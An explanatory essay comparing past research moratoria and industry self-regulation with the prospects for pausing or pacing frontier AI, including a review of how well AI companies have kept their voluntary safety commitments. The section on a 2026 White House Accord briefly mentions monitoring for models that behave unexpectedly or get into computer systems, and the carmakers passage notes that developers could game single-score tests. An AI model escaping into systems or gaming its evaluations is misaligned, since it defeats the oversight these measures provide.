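In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared creating new diseases. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes the two kinds of experiment they wanted stopped. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small loops of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. For a third kind, which used ordinary animal DNA, the letter asked only for care.

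Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists disliked it. Both helped organise the response, so they are not neutral. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase and may not be independent confirmation. But the claim is plausible, because few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments, and biologists who broke the moratorium could get credit only by publishing, which would have exposed them.

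The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present. Working groups had assessed the hazards in the preceding months. The scientists had little data and did not all agree, but most decided that research should resume under strict rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted two principles: every experiment should be designed with containment in mind, and the containment should match the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that still ruled out some experiments. Officials relaxed them as evidence came in, and by 1995 most of this research was unregulated.

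Asilomar is one example of how a halt could end. Scientists let the safer experiments go ahead and learned from them, without first proving that the research was safe. This approach is closer to a conditional commitment than to a ban until proven safe. It worked because a laboratory could contain a mistake and the danger turned out to be very small. Berg wrote that by 2004 researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore shows that scientists can stop for eight months, but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

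Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same method would work for later disputes. In 1974 the scientists doing the research had raised the alarm themselves, somewhat against their own interests, and they settled the matter before any entrenched opposition formed. Later disputes involved more money and deeper moral disagreement. In 1974 no business yet depended on the forbidden experiments, although Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first company to exploit it, was founded in 1976.

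Voluntary restraint can fail when a single group refuses to take part. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the 1974 letter to a request in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway, which left other physicists with much less reason to withhold theirs.

In January 2012, after two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted a year while the World Health Organization and national governments discussed safety rules. Researchers then declared it over in countries that had settled their rules. As in 1974, a breach would probably have come to light when someone published the work. A halt can make later work safer, but it can't remove existing knowledge.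 The two teams already had the most sensitive results when the pause began, and both published their papers during it.

### When a government stops paying

The US government went further in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause. The decision initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later let ten continue. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could legally carry on with such experiments.

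The US pause on funding for some gain-of-function virus research lasted three years. During that time, consultants wrote a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages, and an expert board recommended how to review future projects. In December 2017 the government resumed funding with case-by-case reviews. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

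Another American funding limit offers far better evidence of how much such a policy slows research. Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on them only if it used existing cell lines (populations of cells kept growing in a laboratory). Most of these lines were contaminated with mouse cells and had little value for treating patients. Scientists could use private or state money to create new lines if they kept that work in a separate laboratory.

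A simple comparison of American output before and after 2001 would be misleading, because science was spreading to other countries anyway. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, therefore compared stem-cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields grew out of discoveries made in the United States in 1998 and spread abroad at similar rates at first, but nobody restricted the second one. The economists worked in three steps:

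1. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, from a list the NIH drew up just before the policy, and 51 founding papers on RNA interference.
2. They counted the later papers that cited these each year until 2007, and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.
3. They compared how American output changed relative to foreign output in the two fields, adjusting for the year and for each founding paper's age and general popularity.

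Suppose that before the policy, American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year on stem cells and 100 in another field. Afterwards, Americans publish 90 papers a year on stem cells and foreigners 150, while in the other field Americans publish 120 and foreigners 150. American output on stem cells is then 60% of foreign output, but judging by the other field, it would have been 80% without the policy. Since 60 is three quarters of 80, the policy has cut American stem cell output by 25%.

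| Period | American stem-cell output compared with what was expected |
|---|---|
| **2001** | 51% lower |
| **2002–2003** | 59% lower |
| **2004–2007** | 29% lower on average |
| **2007 alone** | No clear difference |

Overall, Furman and colleagues estimate that American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. If expected output had been the same every year, the shortfalls in the table would add up to nearly three years' worth of papers over seven years.

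The recovery depended on access to other sources of money. At the top 25 American universities, output fell by about a third on average but recovered almost completely after 2003. At other institutions it fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also promised money, but the first state grants, from New Jersey, came in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. Some Americans worked with foreign partners instead. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001, and the shortfall was largest in papers by Americans alone.

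These estimates call for caution. Output had already dropped in 2001, although the policy came in August and research usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Much of that first drop must reflect uncertainty after the 2000 election, which Furman and colleagues treat as part of the same shock. When they compared the restricted field with other stem-cell research, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003, perhaps because scientists had moved from the restricted field into that other research. The estimates also measure American output relative to foreign output, so if foreign laboratories took over work that Americans dropped, the world lost less research than the American figures suggest.

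For AI, the speed of the recovery is more informative than the size of the fall. The policy did the least lasting harm to the institutions with the most money and the best connections, and frontier AI companies have far more of both than Harvard did. They also fund their own research, so a limit on public funding would hardly affect them. A legal limit on private work would be harder to avoid, but if it applied in only one country, researchers could still look for partners abroad, as the stem-cell scientists did.

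### Nuclear tests and germ weapons

States have more to gain from cheating than biologists do, and they can keep the results secret. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. Any of the three could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from its fallout, but a small underground explosion was much harder to distinguish from an earthquake.

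The nuclear testing moratorium lasted 34 months. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb within about two days. By the end of October it had set off the largest bomb ever tested. A series of tests on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists had probably begun preparing during the test-ban talks. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had tested its first bomb in 1960.

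By the usual count, the world's nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958, none in 1959, three in 1960, 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962. That averages 63 a year over the four years after the moratorium began, compared with 55 in 1957. The powers had therefore made up most of the missed tests by the end of 1962. This is a better example of overhang than the land speed record, though an imperfect one, because the number of tests is only a rough guide to how quickly weapons improved. The timing still supports the worry that a pause can end in a burst of activity if both sides use it to prepare.

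The talks held during the moratorium did lead to a treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore covered the tests each side could detect without the other's help, and the three governments largely kept to it. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. About three quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, so the treaty did more to protect people from fallout than to slow the development of weapons. A treaty that capped only large AI training runs, because those are the easiest to see, could have the same weakness.

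The Biological Weapons Convention has a broader ban but much weaker checks. It came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and has no end date, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

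The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

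The cheating therefore went on for 14 years before anyone outside had good evidence of it. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, inspectors had to discover cheating within 31 months on average to deter it. The convention did very little to deter a government that wanted the weapons. It may have worked better as a norm, since no state now admits to having them. But the United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. A government would find it much harder to give up a technology that it expects to decide the balance of power.

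### Where one laboratory is enough

In 2015, scientists asked their colleagues not to make genetic changes to human embryos that would be passed on to future generations. CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing DNA, had made such changes practical. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the proposed ban, finds a close parallel with the 1970s, because in both cases informal discussions led to a published appeal and then a conference. An international summit that December concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. The organisers set no end date for the restraint and could not enforce it.

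In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected, but none warned the public. The work became public because a journalist noticed the trial in a public registry and He then announced it himself. A more secretive scientist might have escaped notice for years. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

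The restraint had lasted about three years before one person broke it. During that time, researchers improved the method and wrote reports on when its use might be acceptable, but they set up no way to report a colleague who went ahead. Most scientists held back, and the breach affected three children, including one born later. That would count as fairly successful for a technology whose harm grows with the number of people who use it, but as a failure for one where a single breach could put everyone at risk.

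A single breach might do that with mirror life. Many biological molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and living things use mostly one form of each. Scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A bacterium built entirely from such molecules might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as most of the viruses and other microbes that attack bacteria.

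In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists thought that making one was at least ten years away and would need large investments.

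In July 2026, when mirror life was still hypothetical, Ireland (2026) wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it was proving harder than people might think. The Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers gave a similar warning this year, that the research organisation RAND published a strategy for stopping anyone from building it, and that experts met in Singapore in September to discuss regulation. The Straits Times article called for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA, while leaving people free to make useful mirror molecules. That freedom makes it hard to know where to set the limit, because each more complex molecule brings a complete cell closer.

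Mirror life is the most encouraging case for people who want to ban superintelligence. Experts largely agreed on a danger that nobody had demonstrated, and some gave up their own plans because of it. But it isn't yet evidence that a ban works, because no one has been able to make a living mirror cell and so break one. The scientists also had little to lose, since they can sell mirror-image drugs without making such a cell, while AI companies expect large profits from the more capable systems that campaigners want to prevent.

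### Technologies that people left alone

The record includes more than formal moratoria. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of dangers to other people. AI Impacts has investigated three cases in detail. The table gives its explanations and its rough estimates of what people gave up, which come from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

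| Technology | What people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Geoengineering**, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
| **Nuclear power**, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public protest, bans and expensive safety rules |
| **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers** | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

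These sums are large even by AI industry standards, but few of those who held back could have kept the money. A government that cooled the planet would share the benefit with every other country, and a company that built nuclear plants would not be paid for the cleaner air. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the main reason to doubt that people in its cases were strongly tempted. AI companies can charge for what their models do, so they are probably under more pressure to continue than an electricity company was.

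Regulators get blamed for approving harmful trials but rarely for blocking useful ones, so they are cautious even when caution leads to more deaths. A new AI agency might behave the same way, which would reassure supporters of a halt and confirm opponents' fears.

A taboo can also end suddenly. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. AI research is already much too large for such a taboo to be likely.

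Nuclear power is a closer match because it was an established industry when opposition grew. Around 1970, rules and protests began to reduce the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. American safety rules eventually raised construction costs about tenfold. AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on selling AI would slow its development similarly, and Anthropic's faster progress with unreleased models this year suggests the effect would be smaller. The construction of a nuclear plant is also easier to detect than what a data centre is computing.

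Leaders in a field can sometimes hold back without losing their lead to rivals. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but the vaccines worked less well, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. It attributes the difference to the West still having the best medical research. That advantage had built up over decades, while the American lead in AI is probably less than a year.

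Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, has compiled a much longer list. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he describes nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust weapons, weather warfare and a plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, all of which governments abandoned. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas later said he had collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed investigation.

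He thinks people underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed but pay little attention to weapons nobody built. Historians who do notice an unbuilt weapon may assume it would never have worked, which would make restraint look rarer than it is.

A list of successes has the opposite bias. 160 cases of restraint would be 32% of 500 technologies that people had strong reasons to build, but only 3% of 5,000, and nobody knows the total. Some of the cases are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but the batteries of the time were heavy and gave the cars a short range. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. The absence of a technology that loses money is weak evidence that people can resist a very profitable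 one.

Nuclear weapons programmes are unusual because we can estimate how many states started or considered. Maas counts between 31 and 38. Ten states built a bomb, so roughly 70% of the programmes stopped short. That is a strong record for a weapon with obvious military value, although some states gave up under American pressure or in return for American protection. But the states that went ahead built tens of thousands of warheads, and if one uncontrolled AI system could endanger everyone, stopping 70% of AI projects would not be enough.

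### Which comparisons with AI hold up

According to Maas, people seem to have found it easier to abandon a technology on their own when development took a long time and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution was in charge, or when the public strongly disliked the idea. The first two conditions are missing from AI, where several companies earn money from each new model, and public opposition has so far been too weak to stop them. The table compares the main cases with frontier AI on the points that matter most for an agreement.

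| Case | Commercial value | Who could defect | How visible a breach was | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Mostly in the future | A small number of laboratories | High once published | Experts disagreed but were willing to wait |
| **Nuclear tests, 1958** | Almost none | Three states, and France outside the moratorium | High for large tests, low for small underground ones | Wide concern about fallout |
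| **Biological weapons, 1975** | None | Any state | Very low | Wide |
| **Dangerous virus research, 2012 and 2014** | Small | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly high once published | Experts were divided |
| **Stem cells, 2001** | Mostly in the future | Anyone with private or foreign money, legally | High | The dispute was moral |
| **Heritable gene editing, 2015** | Small, but could grow | Many laboratories and clinics | Low | Wide agreement that it was too early |
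| **Nuclear power, since about 1970** | Large | Countries that wanted it, legally | Very high | Public and experts often disagreed |
| **Mirror life, 2024** | Little | Nobody yet | Uncertain | Very wide among experts |
| **Frontier AI, 2026** | Very large already | A few companies, mainly in two countries | High for large training runs, low for research and internal use | Deep disagreement |

Asilomar is the most popular comparison for an AI pause and one of the weakest. Berg and his colleagues warned about their own work, as AI company leaders have, but they did not have to explain a delay to shareholders. A rival biologist who broke the moratorium would also have had to publish to benefit, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret advance for months before anyone hears of it.

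The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for an AI treaty because it imposed a broad ban with almost no way to verify compliance. It is more useful as a warning that a great power can hide a weapons programme. Violations of an AI treaty would be easier to detect in one respect, because a large data centre is hard to hide, whereas a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

The nuclear test moratorium more closely resembles a possible deal between Washington and Beijing. A few rival powers stopped tests that each could partly observe, and later turned part of the arrangement into a lasting treaty. But governments owned the bombs and could order the tests to stop, while private companies own the frontier models and earn billions from them. Nuclear power also involved large profits, but opponents held it back country by country, and each country that gave it up could buy its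 energy elsewhere. None of these cases combined large immediate profits, work that a developer could do in secret, and deep disagreement about whether the danger was real.

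## How well voluntary commitments have been kept

Pacing AI development rather than halting it depends on companies keeping their promises, at least until laws replace those promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary safety commitments with President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models can do. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI, so keeping them demanded much less of companies than a pause would.

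### Scoring the 2023 promises

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

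The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. For some of the promises, the table shows how many of the 16 companies had public evidence of keeping them.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| **Report what their models can do** | 16 |
| **Share information with other companies** | 9 |
| **Share non-public information with the government** | 2 |
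| **Red-team for every danger the commitments list** | 2 |
| **Empower their trust and safety teams** | 2 |
| **Run a programme to detect insider threats** | 1 |
| **Help citizens understand the technology** | 0 |

Every company reports what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. There was much less evidence that companies kept promises that mainly benefit other people. They scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the individual scores it reports. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no such models and so passed automatically.

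A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company might protect its weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. But the scoring was generous, because a company got the point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if its other actions worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

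The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that matter most for pacing have the better record, although no one had asked them to delay a product.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies went further, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They agreed to publish the frameworks by February 2025, when governments and companies were due to meet again in Paris.

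Twelve of the 20 companies had published such a policy by December 2025, when METR surveyed what the policies had in common. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline.

The published frameworks also did poorly in one assessment. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have reached only 52%. Most frameworks neither quantified tolerable risk nor specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although the Seoul promise was about intolerable risk. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI and worked on the ratings, had made similar complaints in 2023, so the assessment is neither a new criticism nor a neutral one.

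In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to align superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

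The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, which made it less generous than it sounded. If the company's stock of chips tripled every year, a fifth of the original stock would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. OpenAI published no figures that would have let outsiders check whether it was keeping the promise, so the public learned of the shortfall from people who had worked there.

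### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies reserve the right to lower their safeguards if competitors are less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce its decision publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its decision to adopt the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

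Such clauses can make sense in an assurance game, where a company does best by copying its rival. OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival stops two companies with the same clause from relaxing their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. However, a third company that promised nothing could lead both to relax their safeguards almost to its own level. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also has to judge the rival's, which it usually can't inspect.

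### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped in 2023. It thought one company might not be able to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as protecting weights from the most capable states. In the new policy, Anthropic therefore separates what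 it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In place of the old pledge, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and outsiders review some of the reports.

Critics said Anthropic had abandoned the pledge just as it was about to matter. Chris Painter of METR saw reasons for the change but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Some defenders of voluntary policies reply that they were meant to test precautions for later laws, not to be unbreakable.

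The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the pledge. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and its first policy ruled out using them as an excuse. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the company's promise in Seoul. Hubinger had thought future profits would be easier to give up than present ones, but a company that can rewrite its promise can still take those profits when they arrive. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it will still slow down sometimes, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when.

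Risk reports have made it easier to criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report and concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop work because a reviewer found its reasoning weak.

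### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that get into computer systems unexpectedly.
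2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Sam Altman later cited that promise to support the perplexity limits OpenAI wants, according to Mint.

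The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify what auditors must test. As described, each company mainly polices itself and hires its own auditor, although Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). At the signing, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

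In its first two months, the accord produced mostly plans. Trump announced a government task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December, its members met the six companies and set some dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

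| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee |

The dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no schedule and no way to monitor progress. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report publicly after six months. If the signatories followed that advice, they would publish their first reports at the end of March.

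### Evaluators move in

Anthropic moved faster on its own promise to admit embedded evaluators. A month after Amodei made the promise, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

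Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

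Anthropic's decision to embed METR is the clearest case so far of an AI company giving outsiders something it would have preferred to keep private. But the arrangement did not require Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic chose the evaluator. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the assessment METR published in November.

### When other industries policed themselves

Older industries have made voluntary commitments for long enough to show results. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. For more than a decade no outsider inspected the members, and their trade association expelled no one for breaking the codes.

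Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions of more than 3,000 American chemical plants with the emissions expected from plants of the same size and type. Companies that joined were dirtier than average to begin with, and afterwards they improved no faster than companies that stayed out and, if anything, more slowly. Membership may have protected their reputations without changing much else.

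Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership raised pollution by about 16% but cut accidents by more than two thirds. Both results make sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI companies behave the same way, they will work harder to stop models from embarrassing them or attacking their own servers than to reduce dangers that everyone shares.

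European carmakers made a more precise promise in 1998, when their association pledged to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre to 140 by 2008. Officials could check progress every year, but the target applied to the industry as a whole, so no single company had to meet it. If a company with 5% of the market cut its cars' average emissions by an extra 20 grams, the industry average would fall by only one gram. By 2008 the industry average was about 154 grams.

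The European Union then replaced the pledge with a law that gave each manufacturer its own target and fined it for every gram above that target. A company that sold a million cars and missed by ten grams would have owed €710 million. The industry had to reach an average of 130 grams by 2015 and got to about 120. Some of that reduction appeared only in official tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new cars' emissions on the road exceeded their test results by 9% in 2001 and by 42% in 2015. Manufacturers had become better at passing the test, and AI developers could do the same under any limit based on a single score.

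American nuclear companies did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Its inspectors, many on loan from other member companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of all member companies, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down a plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been asleep on duty. INPO then put so much pressure on the plant's owner that its top executives left.

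Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The regulator also became stricter after 1979, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Neither organization noticed in time that acid was eating through the top of a reactor in Ohio. Workers discovered the damage in 2002.

Nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's mistakes, because another serious accident might have closed every plant in the country. Federal law also requires them to contribute if an accident at another plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

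| Scheme | Who checks | Penalty for falling short | Does one member's failure hurt the others? | Threat of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care, until about 2005** | The members themselves | None in practice | Somewhat | Weaker as memories of Bhopal faded | Fewer accidents, but no faster cuts in pollution |
| **Carmakers' pledge, 1998–2008** | Officials, from sales data | None | Hardly | Real but distant | Missed its target |
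| **INPO, since 1979** | Visiting inspectors | Dearer insurance, and pressure from other operators and the regulator | Yes, severely | A regulator could already close plants | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| **White House Accord, 2026** | An auditor each company hires | None | Partly | Weak at federal level | Too early to tell |

INPO had all four conditions, but three older schemes are too few to show how much each condition contributes. The carmakers' scheme does show that good measurement is not enough without penalties, and Responsible Care shows that a shared scare soon wears off without inspections.

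The accord provides for some inspection but no penalties. AI companies share some of the damage when one of them fails. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led to bills that would restrict all of them. But they can also benefit from a rival's disgrace by taking its customers. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew. A compulsory insurance pool like theirs would give AI companies more reason to watch each other.

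The threat of federal regulation is weak because the president opposes it, though some companies have asked for it. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball expects the United States to keep relying on self-regulation.

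### Promises that have become law

Common Dreams reported that Representative Casar answered Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Several of the promises made since 2023 are already law in some places. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws exempt developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Illinois has also made some of the companies' commitments legally binding.

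The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the models from theft and report incidents. Most of the leading American companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is close to what they promised in Seoul. They still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the EU can now question their judgement.

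California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every 11 minutes. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. California's law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not prevent the change. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed it before the law could take effect.

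The American laws may not last. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress did so and put no federal duties in their place, publishing and following a safety framework would become voluntary again in the United States.
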